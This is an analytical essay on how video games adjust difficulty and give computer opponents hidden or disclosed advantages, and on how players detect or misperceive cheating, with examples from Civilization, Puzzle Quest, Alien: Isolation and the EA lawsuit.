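In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), four players fight hordes of infected people, and a program called the Director estimates each player's stress from events such as injuries and enemies killed at close range. The Director lets the pressure build to a peak, holds it there for a few seconds and then stops sending crowds for a while so that the team can recover. The studio, Valve, presented this as a way to control the game's pacing, not its overall difficulty. A strong team will still reach a peak, though it may take more enemies.

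A program can also adjust a level before anyone plays it. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a system that generates levels for a game in which the player flies a ship through waves of enemies. A test bot plays each level, and the system measures the difficulty and edits the level until the difficulty is within 0.06 of a target. Raising the enemies' rate of fire and adding waves both stopped increasing the measured difficulty at about 0.27, less than half that of the standard level, because most shots never came near the ship. To make levels harder than that, the system had to use enemies that aimed at the ship, stayed on screen longer and took more hits to destroy.

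### Why players pretend to be weak

All of these systems treat poor performance as a sign that the player needs help. Once players know how a game measures performance, they can do poorly on purpose to get that help.

In *Homeworld*, a series of space strategy games, players keep their fleet from one mission to the next, and the game matches the enemy's forces to the size of that fleet. This was meant to keep battles challenging for players who lost few ships. But players can also retire ships and get back some of their value as resources. Some players retired most of their fleet just before a mission ended, faced a smaller enemy in the next one and spent the resources on new ships.

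Suppose, for simplicity, that the enemy gets 80 ships for every 100 the player brings, and that retiring a ship returns its full cost. A player who arrives with 100 ships outnumbers the enemy by 5 to 4. If the player instead retires 80 ships before arriving, the remaining 20 face only 16, and rebuilding the other 80 gives the player an advantage of more than 6 to 1. Even if retiring a ship returned only half its cost, the player could rebuild 40 and have 60 ships against 16.

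*The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a 2006 role-playing game, makes most enemies stronger as the player's level rises. Levelling up can therefore be a disadvantage for characters who do it through peaceful skills, such as haggling, because they meet stronger monsters without having become much better at fighting. Characters level up only when they sleep, so players could practise their skills, avoid sleeping and keep their enemies weak, though they missed some of the better equipment.

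No adjustment rule can remove this incentive completely and still do its job. If a game becomes easier whenever some measurement falls, anyone who wants an easier game has a reason to lower that measurement. The program responds only to the measurement, so a strong player who produces the same number as a weak one gets the same help. Pretending to be weak is worthwhile whenever the later help outweighs what the player gives up to get it. Players who retired a fleet gave up little and made the whole next mission easier. In *Left 4 Dead*, a team would have to take real injuries to earn a short rest, so pretending isn't worthwhile.

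The most common protection is to hide the rule, as *Resident Evil 4* and *Pure* did, but this stops working for anyone who reads a guide. A designer can also measure something harder to fake. The trick in *Homeworld*, for example, would fail if the game counted the player's unspent resources along with the ships.

Limiting how far a game adjusts its difficulty gives players less reason to pretend to be weak, while still helping those who struggle. Bethesda did this in *Skyrim*, the sequel to *Oblivion*, by setting a minimum level for enemies in many places. Players who stay weak will find some of these places too dangerous, and those who become strong can return to an easy area and notice the difference. *Resident Evil 4* goes further in its hardest mode, which fixes the rank at its maximum, so playing badly doesn't make the game easier.

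The fighting game *God Hand* (2006) shows its difficulty level on screen. The level rises as the player lands blows and dodges attacks, falls when the player gets hit, and determines how much each defeated enemy is worth. Players who let themselves be hit get easier fights but earn less money, so many have a reason to push the level up. Players who are struggling also earn less, though they most need the money for new moves.

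## What extra advantages does the computer get, and which do players accept?

In large strategy games, studios often have to strengthen the computer by giving it advantages the player lacks. *Civilization* players take turns and can think for as long as they like, so the program can't exploit their slow reactions. In his Game Developer column on cheating, Soren Johnson gives this as the reason for the computer's bonuses in the series.

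A good strategy opponent is also hard to program. Gomme's doctoral thesis, *Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI* (2023), lists some of the reasons. The program has little time each turn to choose among a huge number of actions, and much of the map is hidden from it. Testing is slow because a full game takes hours, so the studio Creative Assembly runs its AI players against each other over the weekend and analyses the logs afterwards.

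Players also find combinations of rules that the program fails to use. Firaxis, which makes *Civilization*, said that players of *Civilization VII* at high difficulty could exploit bonuses that add up "while the AI struggles to keep up". Firaxis removed almost all of these bonuses, which should narrow the gap without giving the computer an advantage, but studios more often give it one.

### What the computer gets

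Games commonly let the computer build things with less work. Suppose that each side produces 10 units of work per turn and a soldier takes 50, so the player gets one every five turns. If the computer needs 20 percent less work, a soldier takes it 40 units, and it gets one every four turns. After 100 turns, the player has built 20 soldiers and the computer 25.

A studio can also give the computer free units. If the computer pays full price but gets a free soldier every 20 turns, it will also have 25 soldiers after 100 turns.

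Extra information is a third kind of help. Strategy games usually hide ground that a player's units cannot see, which players call the fog of war. The program can ignore the fog and send its army straight to an undefended city.

Finally, a game can have rules that single out the human. Computer players might attack a human who is in the lead but not a computer player who is, or charge the human more in a trade. Such rules can make the human lose even though they give the computer players no extra soldiers or money.

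### How *Civilization* players reacted

*Civilization* gives the computer discounts on units, buildings and technologies, which become penalties at the lowest difficulty levels. Johnson writes that these discounts never made players very angry. They are too small to notice on any one turn, and players who look into the details usually understand why the computer needs them.

Players were less willing to accept free units. In the first *Civilization*, the computer could create units under the fog of war, which players took as proof that it played by different rules. The computer in the first *Warcraft* also created soldiers out of sight, but it stopped in time for the player to win.

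The computer also sometimes received a free Wonder, a great building that only one empire can complete. Suppose a Wonder would take the player 30 turns. A rival that starts at the same time with a 20 percent discount will finish it in 24, and the player will have wasted 24 turns of work. The player loses just as much if the game gives the rival the Wonder on turn 24. Johnson reports that players accepted losing to the discount but not to the gift, probably because they could have beaten the discounted rival by starting earlier or putting more work into the Wonder.

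In the same game, the computer automatically declared war on a human who was leading in 1900 AD. Players felt that the computer was ganging up on them, although Johnson thinks most of them would have attacked the leader themselves in a game against other people. As Johnson describes it, however, the rule applied only when the human was ahead, whereas a person would attack any leader. The rule also came close to his definition of unfairness because it punished players for doing well. He thinks a game should reward successful play and not punish it arbitrarily to keep up the challenge.

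Johnson is a good source on what players complained about, because he worked on the series and read its forums, but he gives no counts of complaints. The discounts may have drawn little anger partly because few players knew how much they helped the computer.

### Trading that looked like a conspiracy

By *Civilization III*, the designers had made sure that the computer ignored whether a rival was human when it conducted diplomacy. Players still accused it of ganging up on them, this time because of how it traded.

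The game let empires sell technologies to each other. The seller kept the technology, so it made sense to accept 20 gold from a neighbour who had only 20 gold. Good human players had worked out when to demand the full price and when to take whatever they could get, and Johnson's team programmed the computer to do the same.

Suppose seven computer empires each research a different technology over ten turns and then sell them to one another. Each ends up with seven technologies after researching only one, while a human who doesn't trade has only one. Every sale benefits both sides, and no computer player needs a plan against the human. But the human sees only that the computer empires have almost the same technologies and keep passing new ones around. Many players concluded that the computer empires had formed a cartel.

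For *Civilization IV*, the team "intentionally crippled" the computer players' ability to trade with one another. The previous game had treated everyone alike but felt unfair, and putting the computer players at a disadvantage made the new one feel fairer. Johnson does not say how much weaker this made them, but a studio that removes a useful tactic must help the computer in some other way to keep the game equally hard.

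### When the discounts get large

Later games in the series give the computer advantages far larger than a discount nobody notices. In *Which file governs AI difficulty bonuses*, a fan forum thread, a *Civilization VI* player worked out the bonuses from the game's data files. Each step up in difficulty adds 20 percent to the computer's production and gold and 8 percent to its science, culture and faith, and makes its units slightly stronger in combat. By this count, the computer gets 60 percent more production at the Immortal level. In the earlier example, it would have 32 soldiers after 100 turns to the player's 20, not counting any free starting units.

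Gomme studied what annoys players about such opponents. He collected 219 comments from 37 threads about the AI on forums for *Civilization VI* and *Endless Space 2*, a game about galactic empires. He discarded another 730 comments, mostly because they expressed no opinion of the AI. He grouped recurring complaints about *Endless Space 2* into categories, then tested these on the *Civilization* comments and revised them until they fitted both games.

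Gomme concluded that players have four expectations of an opponent:

- It competes for victory strongly enough to create tension, but not so strongly that the player has no chance.
- It plays by the same rules as the player.
- It has understandable reasons for what it does.
- Other players can teach it or persuade it to behave differently.

He says these expectations arise because the computer rules an empire just as the player does. If the game allowed it, the player could load a saved game and take over the computer's side.

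The comments about fair play conflict with Johnson's claim that discounts never caused much anger. One *Civilization VI* player called the computer's bonuses "insane", mainly because of the production boost and free units at the start. The size of the bonuses is probably part of the explanation, since a player may overlook a rival that builds slightly faster but not one whose army is far too large for that point in the game.

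For some players, the value of a win depends on what kind of opponent they beat. Gomme reports that some would prefer an AI that didn't cheat even if the game turned out exactly the same. Another commenter could not tell whether a harder opponent was smarter or just had more advantages, but would be "quite impressed" if it was smarter.

Some players objected to unequal terms rather than to extra resources. One complained that an ally wanted technologies worth 70,000 science in exchange for one worth 7,000. Others objected that their computer allies took them into wars they could not refuse.

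This kind of study can show what players complain about, but not how many players share those complaints. Gomme was looking for frustrations, and players who enjoy beating an opponent with large bonuses have less reason to start a thread about it.

### Advantages that players ask for

Johnson distinguishes cheating from difficulty levels, because a player who picks a hard level has asked for an extra challenge. A *disclosed advantage* is a benefit to one side that the game states openly, for example in a difficulty menu. *StarCraft II* labels its strongest computer opponents "Cheater" and names map vision and extra resources in the labels. Johnson admits that the line between difficulty and cheating is unclear in practice.

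According to Gameranx, raising the difficulty in *Civilization VII* changes only which advantages the computer gets, not how it behaves. These advantages include more production, gold, science and culture, better starting units and greater combat strength. Players who choose a harder level in the hope of a cleverer opponent may not realize this.

Firaxis has published some of the numbers. Firaxis' *Patch 1.1.1* (2025) lists how much extra experience the computer's army commanders gain at each level.

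| Difficulty level | Extra experience for the computer's commanders |
| --- | --- |
| Scribe | −20% |
| Governor | 0% |
| Viceroy | 40% |
| Sovereign | 60% |
| Immortal | 80% |
| Deity | 100% |

The patch notes also say that commanders "will now correctly gain" these bonuses, so earlier versions presumably applied them incorrectly. The advantages a studio announces can differ from the ones the program gives.

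Firaxis' *Update 1.2.2* (2025) lets people playing alone set each of the computer's bonuses separately. The studio gives the example of a player who dislikes the computer's economic bonuses at the hardest level but enjoys its strength in combat. Unlike a difficulty menu, this lets players remove the advantage that bothers them and keep the rest.

Some players want the computer to have even more help. *Taefin's More AI Cheats* offers a modification of *Civilization VII* that raises most of the computer's production bonuses at the hardest level from 80 to 120 percent, and its gold bonus to 200 percent. The computer then built surprisingly large armies, and the modification's creator, Taefin, wasn't sure why. The effect depends on how the game applies the bonus. If the bonus adds to output, 120 percent lets the computer build 2.2 soldiers for every one it would have built without a bonus. If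 the game treats the bonus as a discount, anything above 99 percent might make soldiers free.

The game also has an openly stated rule that depends on what the human does. *Civilization VII* divides history into ages, and players can keep their civilization or switch to another when a new age begins. Firaxis' *Update 1.4.0* explains that computer players make the same choice as the human by default, and that players can change this in the settings. Like the automatic war of 1900, the rule singles out the human, but it does not punish anyone for being ahead.

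### The secret rule in *NBA Jam*

The 1993 basketball game *NBA Jam* had no menu warning about its most famous bias. Mark Turmell, the lead designer and programmer, supported the Detroit Pistons, bitter rivals of the Chicago Bulls. In 2008 he confirmed a rumour that he had rigged the game. He said that "special code" made the Bulls' last-second shots in close games against the Pistons "average out to be bricks", or bad misses, according to Sports Illustrated's *NBA Jam Creator Admits the Game Is Rigged Against the Chicago Bulls*.

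Turmell again confirmed that he wrote the rule in an interview with Ars Technica, calling it "the one way I could get back at the Bulls". NBC Sports Chicago, which quotes the interview, reports that the Bulls missed these shots automatically, but the phrase "average out" suggests that their chances were only lower. The exact strength of the rule is therefore unclear.

As Turmell describes it, the rule depended on which teams were playing, regardless of who controlled them. It would therefore help the computer when a person played as the Bulls against the Pistons, and help the person when they swapped teams. It would also affect matches between two people, as the secret help for newcomers did in *Gears of War*, though that help was meant for beginners and Turmell's rule came from a rivalry between basketball teams.

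Players of Johnson's *Civilization* could look up the computer's discounts and see that it needed them, but anyone who looked into the *NBA Jam* rule would find no such reason for it. NBC Sports Chicago covered the confession as a mock scandal, but its reaction is weak evidence of how a player would have felt in 1993 on learning why they had just lost.

### A monster that gets hints

In *Alien: Isolation*, a 2014 horror game, the player hides from a monster that ordinary weapons cannot kill. In *Should the Monster Play Fair?*, Švelch studied how players explained the monster's behaviour to one another and whether they thought it was fair. He collected discussions from three forums between October 2014 and October 2017 and analysed 42 posts closely.

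Two systems control the Alien in Alien: Isolation. One moves it in response to what it can see and hear. The other, called the Director, measures how threatened the player has been. If the threat has been low for long enough, the Director gives the Alien the player's rough location. The studio did not explain this publicly until 2016, so players had to guess why the Alien kept turning up.

They made three main complaints.

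| Complaint | What was true |
| --- | --- |
| The Alien is "psychic" and knows where the player is | The Director periodically gives it a rough location |
| The Alien teleports | The developers say this happens only twice, to place it in scripted scenes |
| An invisible tether keeps the Alien near the player | The game's files contain settings for how far it may wander from the player |

The Alien is faster and stronger than the player's character and cannot be defeated, but the hints it received about the player's location felt unfair because it had not found that information for itself. Some players compared the game to hide and seek against someone who already knew where they were.

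This complicates Gomme's explanation. He links the demand for equal rules to opponents that have the same role as the player, and a monster does not. The players who called the Alien unfair wanted hiding to work, because it was the skill they were supposed to master. They did not want the Alien to be their equal in strength. Similarly, a strategy player can accept a rival with more resources but resent one that sees through the fog of war, if scouting and surprise are supposed to matter.

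Other players defended the Alien. Švelch calls them experientialists, because they cared mainly about what it felt like to face the monster. They argued that monsters are not supposed to be fair, and that the player should feel as helpless as the heroine of the 1979 film *Alien*. The players he calls simulationists expected the Alien to be a separate creature that used only its own senses. Most of the posts came from simulationists, but Švelch warns against assuming that most players agreed with them, because people who want to work out a game's rules have more to discuss.

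One of the game's tricks drew no criticism. After the player has hidden in lockers several times, the Alien may start looking inside them, as if it had learned from experience. The program contains such behaviours from the start and unlocks them as the game progresses. Players knew as little about this trick as about the Director's hints, but it looked like something a clever animal might do. The study can't show whether they would have minded if they had known how it worked.

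Švelch suggests that players might have been less confused if they had known about the Director, as *Left 4 Dead* players did. He adds that explaining it might have spoiled the monster's mystery, which mattered much less in a game about shooting crowds of zombies.

### Is the player always right?

Johnson ends his column with the rule that "when the question is one of fairness, the player is always right." This is sensible practical advice because a studio sells an experience, and someone who spends an evening feeling cheated has had a bad one even if the program followed the rules. The *Civilization III* team could have explained on a forum why selling cheaply to a poor neighbour is good business, but most players would never have read it.

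Players' mistaken beliefs about a game can show a studio what they want, and sometimes the studio can make those beliefs true. Turmell originally planned to give the athletes in *NBA Jam* no individual ratings. He told the podcast Gameplay that people playing an early version imagined the ratings were there anyway. That night he and his colleagues added four ratings, including speed and power, to the team selection screen, and he spent the next few weeks making them affect the game.

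Following players' beliefs meant giving up more in *Civilization IV*. Johnson believed the computer should be able to use every option in a strategy game, but his team restricted trade between computer players. This took away a legitimate tactic that good human players used. The complaint was accurate about how the game felt but wrong about the cause, because the computer players had not formed a cartel.

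A studio that takes the player's explanation literally may also fix the wrong thing. Players of *Alien: Isolation* complained that the Alien teleported, because they had watched it vanish from their motion tracker and then attack from behind. Removing teleportation would not have satisfied them, since the Alien hardly ever teleported. Critics of the teleportation theory pointed out that the tracker has a short range and the Alien is very fast. A clearer tracker might have answered the complaint without changing the Alien, but it would also have made the game less frightening.

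Fans loosened the supposed tether in the game's most downloaded modification, which let the Alien wander further from the player. Some people found the Alien's behaviour more natural, but the change seemed to break other parts of the game, and one player decided that the monster had become "too unpredictable". Johnson's rule also doesn't help when players disagree, as they did about the Alien.

Studios can also show players what happened. Gomme gives the example of shooters that replay a player's death from the killer's point of view, which can clear an honest opponent or expose a cheat. He says this is difficult in a strategy game because there is no single moment of death to replay, a useful recording might have to cover hours of play, and it would reveal secrets about the rival's empire that still matter.

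Johnson's most extreme proposal concerns the puzzle game *Puzzle Quest*, whose developers insisted that it was fair while players accused it of cheating. He suggests that the game should have given lucky breaks only to the human and balanced this with openly stated changes to the computer's equipment and spells. This might have stopped the complaints, but the developers could no longer have truthfully promised that both sides had the same chance of a lucky break.

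## Can players tell when the computer is cheating?

The players who accused *Puzzle Quest* of cheating were wrong, but players are sometimes right. A player can miss a hidden advantage that the computer has, or raise a *false alarm* by believing that it cheats when it does not. Avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. A player who accuses the computer after one bad evening will catch more real cheating than one who waits for more evidence, but will also accuse more programs that play fair.

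### A fair game that looked rigged

*Puzzle Quest* (2007) is a role-playing game whose battles take place on a board of coloured gems. The player and the computer take turns swapping neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of a kind. A completed line disappears and gives magic power to whoever made it, or hurts the opponent if the pieces are skulls. New pieces then drop in from above. Sometimes three new pieces in a column happen to match, and the side whose turn it is scores again without making another move.

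In his Game Developer column, Soren Johnson puts the odds of three new pieces matching by chance at about 2 percent. That fits a board with seven equally common kinds of piece, since the second and third pieces each have a one in seven chance of matching the first. The odds are the same for the player and the computer. But the new pieces come from out of sight, so a player who sees the computer get a free match can't tell whether the program picked the pieces.

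Suppose each side makes 20 matches in a battle, and the refill after each match has a 2 percent chance of being lucky. In about one battle in 25, the computer will get at least two lucky refills and the player will get none. Anyone who plays for a few weeks will probably see a battle like that, and it will look just like a rigged one.

By April 2007, the second most common complaint about Puzzle Quest was that its AI cheated, according to Engadget's *Puzzle Quest's AI doesn't cheat, but you can!* (2007). The most common was that copies were hard to find in shops. Steve Fawkner, the lead developer, assured players that the AI had no unseen advantages. He had worked on the code himself, and said he was too lazy to have programmed anything that advanced. For readers who still weren't convinced, Engadget printed a sequence of button presses that opened a hidden menu and let them cheat.

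Fawkner gave a fuller account many years later, in Kotaku's *The Match-3 RPG That Started It All Is Back*. People in focus tests had said the game felt as if it was cheating, so his team tracked what it called "lucky events". A lucky drop felt natural when it helped the player but felt like cheating when it helped the computer. The team's experiments suggested that players had to be lucky two to three times as often as the computer for a game to feel fair.

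After the launch, the studio patched the game to reduce the computer's luck. When three matching gems or a row of skulls were about to drop for the computer, the program occasionally replaced them with something less useful, but it never did this to the player. Johnson proposed something similar in 2009, apparently without knowing that the studio had done it or was about to. Players who kept complaining after the patch were making both mistakes, because they imagined that the computer had an advantage and didn't notice that they had a real one.

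### When good play looks like luck

Justin Libby, an engineer at Demiurge Studios, once nearly snapped his handheld console in half over the boss battles in *Puzzle Quest*. When he joined the team behind a successor, *Marvel Puzzle Quest*, he read the code to find out whether that game cheated. In a post for Demiurge Studios (2015), he reports that the program listed every possible swap and gave each ten points per matched tile, plus one point if the match charged an ability. It then played the highest-scoring swap. It didn't look ahead or set up combinations, and it couldn't recognise a line of five.

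The program also refilled the board without cheating, choosing each new tile separately at random, with about a 15 percent chance for each of six colours and 11 percent for a special tile. At those rates, three new tiles in a column match about 2.1 percent of the time, almost exactly Johnson's figure for the older game.

Libby thought players suspected the program of cheating partly because it never missed a line of four, which people sometimes do even after years of practice. This made a very simple opponent seem cleverer than it was. The development director had written its rules for an early version and meant to improve them, but players already thought its moves were too good. Libby wrote a better version anyway. It felt much harder in his tests, and the team decided not to release it because they couldn't predict how it would affect the rest of the game.

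Backgammon programs attract similar complaints about their dice. A player can send back an opposing piece that stands alone by landing on it. If nothing is in the way, 17 of the 36 possible rolls will hit a lone piece six spaces away, but only six will hit one seven spaces away. Given the choice, a strong program will usually leave its piece seven spaces away. Its human opponent then misses five times out of six and may blame the dice, although the dice are fair and the program's positioning made a hit less likely. Some programs let suspicious players roll real dice and type in the results.

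Sid Meier, the creator of *Civilization*, described the same problem in strategy games in a 2010 talk to developers. Players want an opponent that can outsmart them but may suspect that it "peeked behind the curtain" when it does something brilliant, according to Kotaku's *Civilization Creator Explains Why Everything Game Devs Know Is Wrong*. An opponent that infers the player's likely plan from visible clues may make the same move as one that sees through the fog of war.

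### Odds that feel wrong

Most of these suspicions concern events whose odds the player never sees, but Meier found that players also distrust odds shown on screen. *Civilization Revolution*, a console version of the series, showed the strength of both units before a battle. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* gives Meier's example of a unit with strength 1.5 attacking one with strength 0.5. The attacker should win three times in four, but testers expected to win every time and complained when they lost.

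When Meier reversed the odds, the same testers still "felt they could win" at one to three, as he put it in VentureBeat's *Quotes from Sid Meier's keynote GDC speech* (2010). They would accept losing some battles at two to one, but they expected to win at 20 to 10, the same ratio, because an advantage of ten looks bigger than an advantage of one.

Losing streaks also caused trouble. At two to one, a player loses a third of the time and so has a one in 27 chance of losing any given three battles in a row. Over 100 battles, a fair game will produce two or three such streaks on average. Meier changed the calculation to take earlier battles into account and to let players win more often at three to one. At the same conference, Rob Pardo of Blizzard described a similar change to *World of Warcraft*, where players had blamed the random number generator when monsters went a long time without dropping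 an item they needed. Blizzard made the chance of a drop rise after each kill until the item was certain to appear.

These players wrongly suspected cheating when the displayed odds were accurate, but were content once the odds were misleading. Suppose the altered game let them win 85 percent of their three-to-one battles instead of 75 percent. A record of about 100 battles would probably have exposed this, but players who are winning have little reason to keep one. Meier said that players gladly credit wins to their own play but often blame losses on the game. Game Developer's *Sid Meier's Lessons on Gamer Psychology* quotes his warning that whenever something random happens to a player, "paranoia sets in".

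### How many refills would prove it?

A *Puzzle Quest* player who wanted to test the computer honestly would have to count its refills, both the lucky ones and the ordinary ones. Suppose the player suspects that the computer gets a lucky refill 4 percent of the time instead of the fair 2 percent. The player accepts a 5 percent risk of accusing a fair game and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a rigged one. If $p_0$ is the fair rate and $p_1$ the suspected rate, the number of refills to log is about

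$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the player needs to watch about 390 refills. A fair game will produce about eight lucky ones and a rigged game about 16, so the player should accuse the computer if it gets 13 or more. At 20 refills a battle, 390 refills take about 20 battles.

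The number depends heavily on the size of the advantage.

| Computer's true rate of lucky refills | Refills to log |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | about 40 |
| 4% | about 390 |
| 3% | about 1,400 |
| 2.5% | about 5,200 |

These figures assume that the player knows the fair rate. A player who doesn't must compare the computer's refills with their own, and needs about 900 refills from each side to tell 4 percent from 2 percent.

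Even careful tests would produce many false accusations in a popular game. If 100,000 people each logged 390 refills in a fair game, about 5,000 of them (5 percent) would wrongly conclude that it cheats. The other 95,000 would have little reason to post, so the game's forum might fill with honest records that all seem to show cheating. The false alarm rate will be far higher than 5 percent among players who check their totals after every battle and stop as soon as the result looks suspicious.

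Memory is much less reliable than a log. Players remember the computer's free matches, but hardly any remember the hundreds of refills in which nothing happened, so they can't work out a rate. They also tend to start paying attention after an unlucky battle and then count that battle as evidence, even though it made them suspicious in the first place.

Players are also likely to forget more of their own luck than of the computer's. Libby noticed that his own long chains of matches felt great but also expected, because he was in control, while the computer's left him "powerless and enraged". He later remembered the frustration. Suppose a player remembers every lucky refill the computer gets but only half of their own. In a fair game, the computer will seem twice as lucky, just as if its rate were 4 percent and the player's were 2. Playing more doesn't correct this impression, because the player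 keeps forgetting half of their own lucky refills.

This could explain Fawkner's finding. If people notice or remember between a third and a half of their own lucky breaks, they would need two to three times as many for a game to feel even. But his team recorded how often lucky events happened and how fair the game felt, and did not test players' memory.

### What players can read from an opponent's moves

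Even if players can't judge luck, they might be able to recognise an opponent's strategy. In *What You See Is Not What You Get* (2017), a chapter in the third Game AI Pro handbook, Wetzel and Anderson had players compete against two dozen AI opponents in a turn-based strategy game. The players ranked the opponents by difficulty, realism and fun, and said what strategy they thought each one was using.

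More complex programs often scored higher, but players did not find them more difficult, realistic or fun than much simpler ones. The opponent they considered the most realistic was a program based on Monte Carlo simulations, which Wetzel and Anderson call arguably the least human-like in the test. Nothing the researchers examined correlated strongly with how much people enjoyed a particular opponent.

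Wetzel and Anderson discuss eight properties of an opponent, including how predictable it is, how obvious its strategy is, whether it takes revenge, and whether it "hustles", presumably by pretending to be weaker than it is. A player can judge these only by the opponent's moves, and different programs can make the same moves. If an enemy attacks someone who attacked it earlier, it may be taking revenge or just attacking the nearest city.

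*Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, similarly found that learning agents whose overall style of play was closer to that of people did not necessarily seem more human to the people who played against them.

Players are better at recognizing a program when it keeps repeating itself. For *Bot or Not*, researchers released the online game *Korona:Nemesis* and replaced some participants with bots. Players couldn't tell bots trained on human play from real people, but they detected bots that followed simple rules.

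None of these studies tested whether players could spot a hidden advantage. But someone who can't tell a sophisticated program from a simple one will also have trouble telling whether an opponent won through good planning or extra resources.

### How hidden rules come to light

Playing the game is a poor test, so reliable discoveries of cheating mostly come from other evidence, and a recording is the easiest to collect. At 60 frames per second, a car that takes 120 frames to cover a 100-metre straight is travelling at 50 metres per second. If the same car takes only 100 frames whenever it is behind the player, its speed has risen to 60 metres per second. A recording can also show that an enemy fired two frames after the player came into view, or about 33 milliseconds, which is faster than a person can react. A recording would have settled how quickly the cars in *Split/Second* really closed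 a six-second gap.

Players need a large log of results to show that the odds are wrong, because one lucky refill looks the same on video in a fair game and a rigged one. Many players can pool their results as long as they agree on what to record before they start. Otherwise, the people with the most suspicious results will be the most eager to contribute.

Someone who can read a game's code doesn't need statistics to check whether the computer cheats. Libby only had to find the part that chose the computer's moves and the part that chose new tiles. Outsiders rarely have the code, but they can sometimes read a game's data files, as fans did to work out the computer's bonuses in *Civilization VI*. But these files may contain settings that the finished game never uses, or omit rules that programmers wrote into the code, as Mark Turmell did with the missed shots in *NBA Jam*.

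Developers also admit what they did. Turmell confirmed his rule 15 years after the game came out, and Fawkner's account of the patch appeared 18 years after *Puzzle Quest*. Such statements often come when few customers remain who might be offended, and by then the developer may misremember the details, as Ken Levine seems to have done with *BioShock*.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence while people are still buying its game. Players who complained about computer-controlled rivals in Papaya's cash games could not have forced Papaya to do this by posting on a forum.

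### The case against EA

Fans of *FIFA*, a football series from Electronic Arts (EA), had suspected for years that the game secretly decided who would win. In November 2020, three Californians sued EA in federal court over this suspicion. Their complaint, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), covered the 2017 to 2021 editions of *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL*. They wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had bought one of these games since November 2016.

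The dispute was about Ultimate Team, a mode where people build a team from cards representing real athletes. Each card shows a rating out of 99. People can buy packs of random cards with real money, and the best athletes are very rare. The plaintiffs alleged that EA secretly adjusted the difficulty during matches, so that an athlete rated 90 sometimes played like one with a lower rating. They claimed this led people to think their team was weaker than it was and buy more packs.

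The plaintiffs cited EA's patent for dynamic difficulty adjustment as evidence. It describes a system that predicts how long someone will keep playing and then makes changes "undetectable by a user" to keep them playing longer. The complaint contains no match logs or video analysis. The patent is some reason for suspicion, but companies patent many things they never use.

The plaintiffs could hardly have proved their case by playing. A hidden rule that cut a player's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent would take about 620 matches to detect, even if all the opponents were equally good. A rule that helped players after losses and held them back after wins could leave everyone with as many wins as before. To detect that rule, players would have to find an unusual pattern in the order of their wins and losses, but simply matching winners with stronger opponents would produce a similar pattern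 without changing the matches themselves. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that, without a court order, they would find it "impossible" to determine whether future games used such a system.

About a year before the lawsuit, EA had denied the theory and said it would never use the technology to advantage one group of players over another, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Class action lawsuit accuses EA of adjusting difficulty*. This didn't help much, because the plaintiffs listed EA's denials as part of the alleged deception.

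The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case on February 11, 2021, before any trial, as PocketGamer.biz reports in *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it gave them "detailed technical information" and let them speak with its engineers. According to EA, this confirmed that Ultimate Team had no difficulty adjustment or scripting. The company also says the patented technology was never in any of the three series.

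The dismissal is good evidence for EA, though weaker than a court ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to continue the case if they found anything useful, and they had access that ordinary players don't. But the public has only EA's description of what they saw. EA's denial is also narrower than the complaint, which covered every mode, including matches against the computer, and mentioned ways of adapting the difficulty besides the patented one. EA denied using the patented system anywhere, but denied using "anything similar" only in Ultimate Team.

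### The impossible and the unlikely

Players are good at noticing when the computer does something the rules forbid, such as getting free armies in the first *Civilization*. Its small discounts in the same series were much harder to notice, because a player would have had to count units that were mostly out of sight.

The rule in *NBA Jam* was harder to spot than a free army but easier to spot than a discount. If the Bulls normally made 40 percent of their last-second shots and the rule cut this to 10 percent, about 14 shots would be enough to detect the change. But the rule only affected shots at the end of close games against one particular team, so a single player could take months to see that many.

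Like a free army, a lucky refill in *Puzzle Quest* is sudden, easy to see and harmful to the player who sees it, but a fair game must sometimes produce one. So players who are quick to notice a free army are also quick to accuse a fair puzzle game of cheating. To judge it correctly, they would have to tell the impossible from the unlikely, and the game didn't show them the information they needed.

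*Puzzle Quest* could have shown the next few pieces waiting above the board. Players would then have seen a free match coming before the computer moved, and could have tried to take it first or spoil it. This would have changed the game, though, because both sides could have planned around pieces that were previously hidden.

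## Does telling players about hidden help spoil the game?

The makers of *Puzzle Quest* told players that the computer had no hidden advantage, and many refused to believe it. If a studio announces that its game does have hidden rules, players may believe it and enjoy the game less as a result.

Many designers think their tricks work only while they stay secret. Dill said so about the staged last stands in *Warcraft*, and the hidden mechanics that Scheurle collected seem to depend on secrecy too. A player who knows that *BioShock* grants a second of invulnerability near death may no longer feel lucky to have survived. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) made a milder case for subtlety in matches between people, arguing that the usual ways of helping weaker players can be too obvious and can change the nature of the game.

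Soren Johnson took the opposite view in his *Game Developer* column. He argued that players know a developer can make the program do anything, so a game has to earn their trust. He used *Mario Kart*'s visible catch-up rule as his example and concluded that "transparency is the antidote to suspicion and distrust". But he conceded that hidden bonuses are sometimes necessary to give the player a proper challenge.

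Johnson was mostly worried about advantages for the computer, which make players feel cheated when they lose. Dill was writing about a computer that lets the player win, which can make winning feel worthless. Telling players about these adjustments might well remove their suspicion but still spoil their wins. Most of the experiments don't test either case directly, because they study help given to one person playing against another.

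### Help in matches between people

Several of these experiments use shooters, where a program can help a weaker player aim. *Bullet magnetism* bends a shot towards the target, and an *area cursor* enlarges the region in which a shot counts as a hit. Vicencio-Moreira (2016), in *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, found that neither made matches closer when he first tried them in a realistic game. A later version worked much better, combining bullet magnetism with changes to damage and an icon that marked the opponent's position, even behind an obstacle. The player being helped can see that icon, but the opponent may not know about it.

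In *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter* (2016), Depping, Mandryk and colleagues, including Vicencio-Moreira, tested whether help with aiming affects players differently when they know about it. Knowing did not appear to harm their experience.

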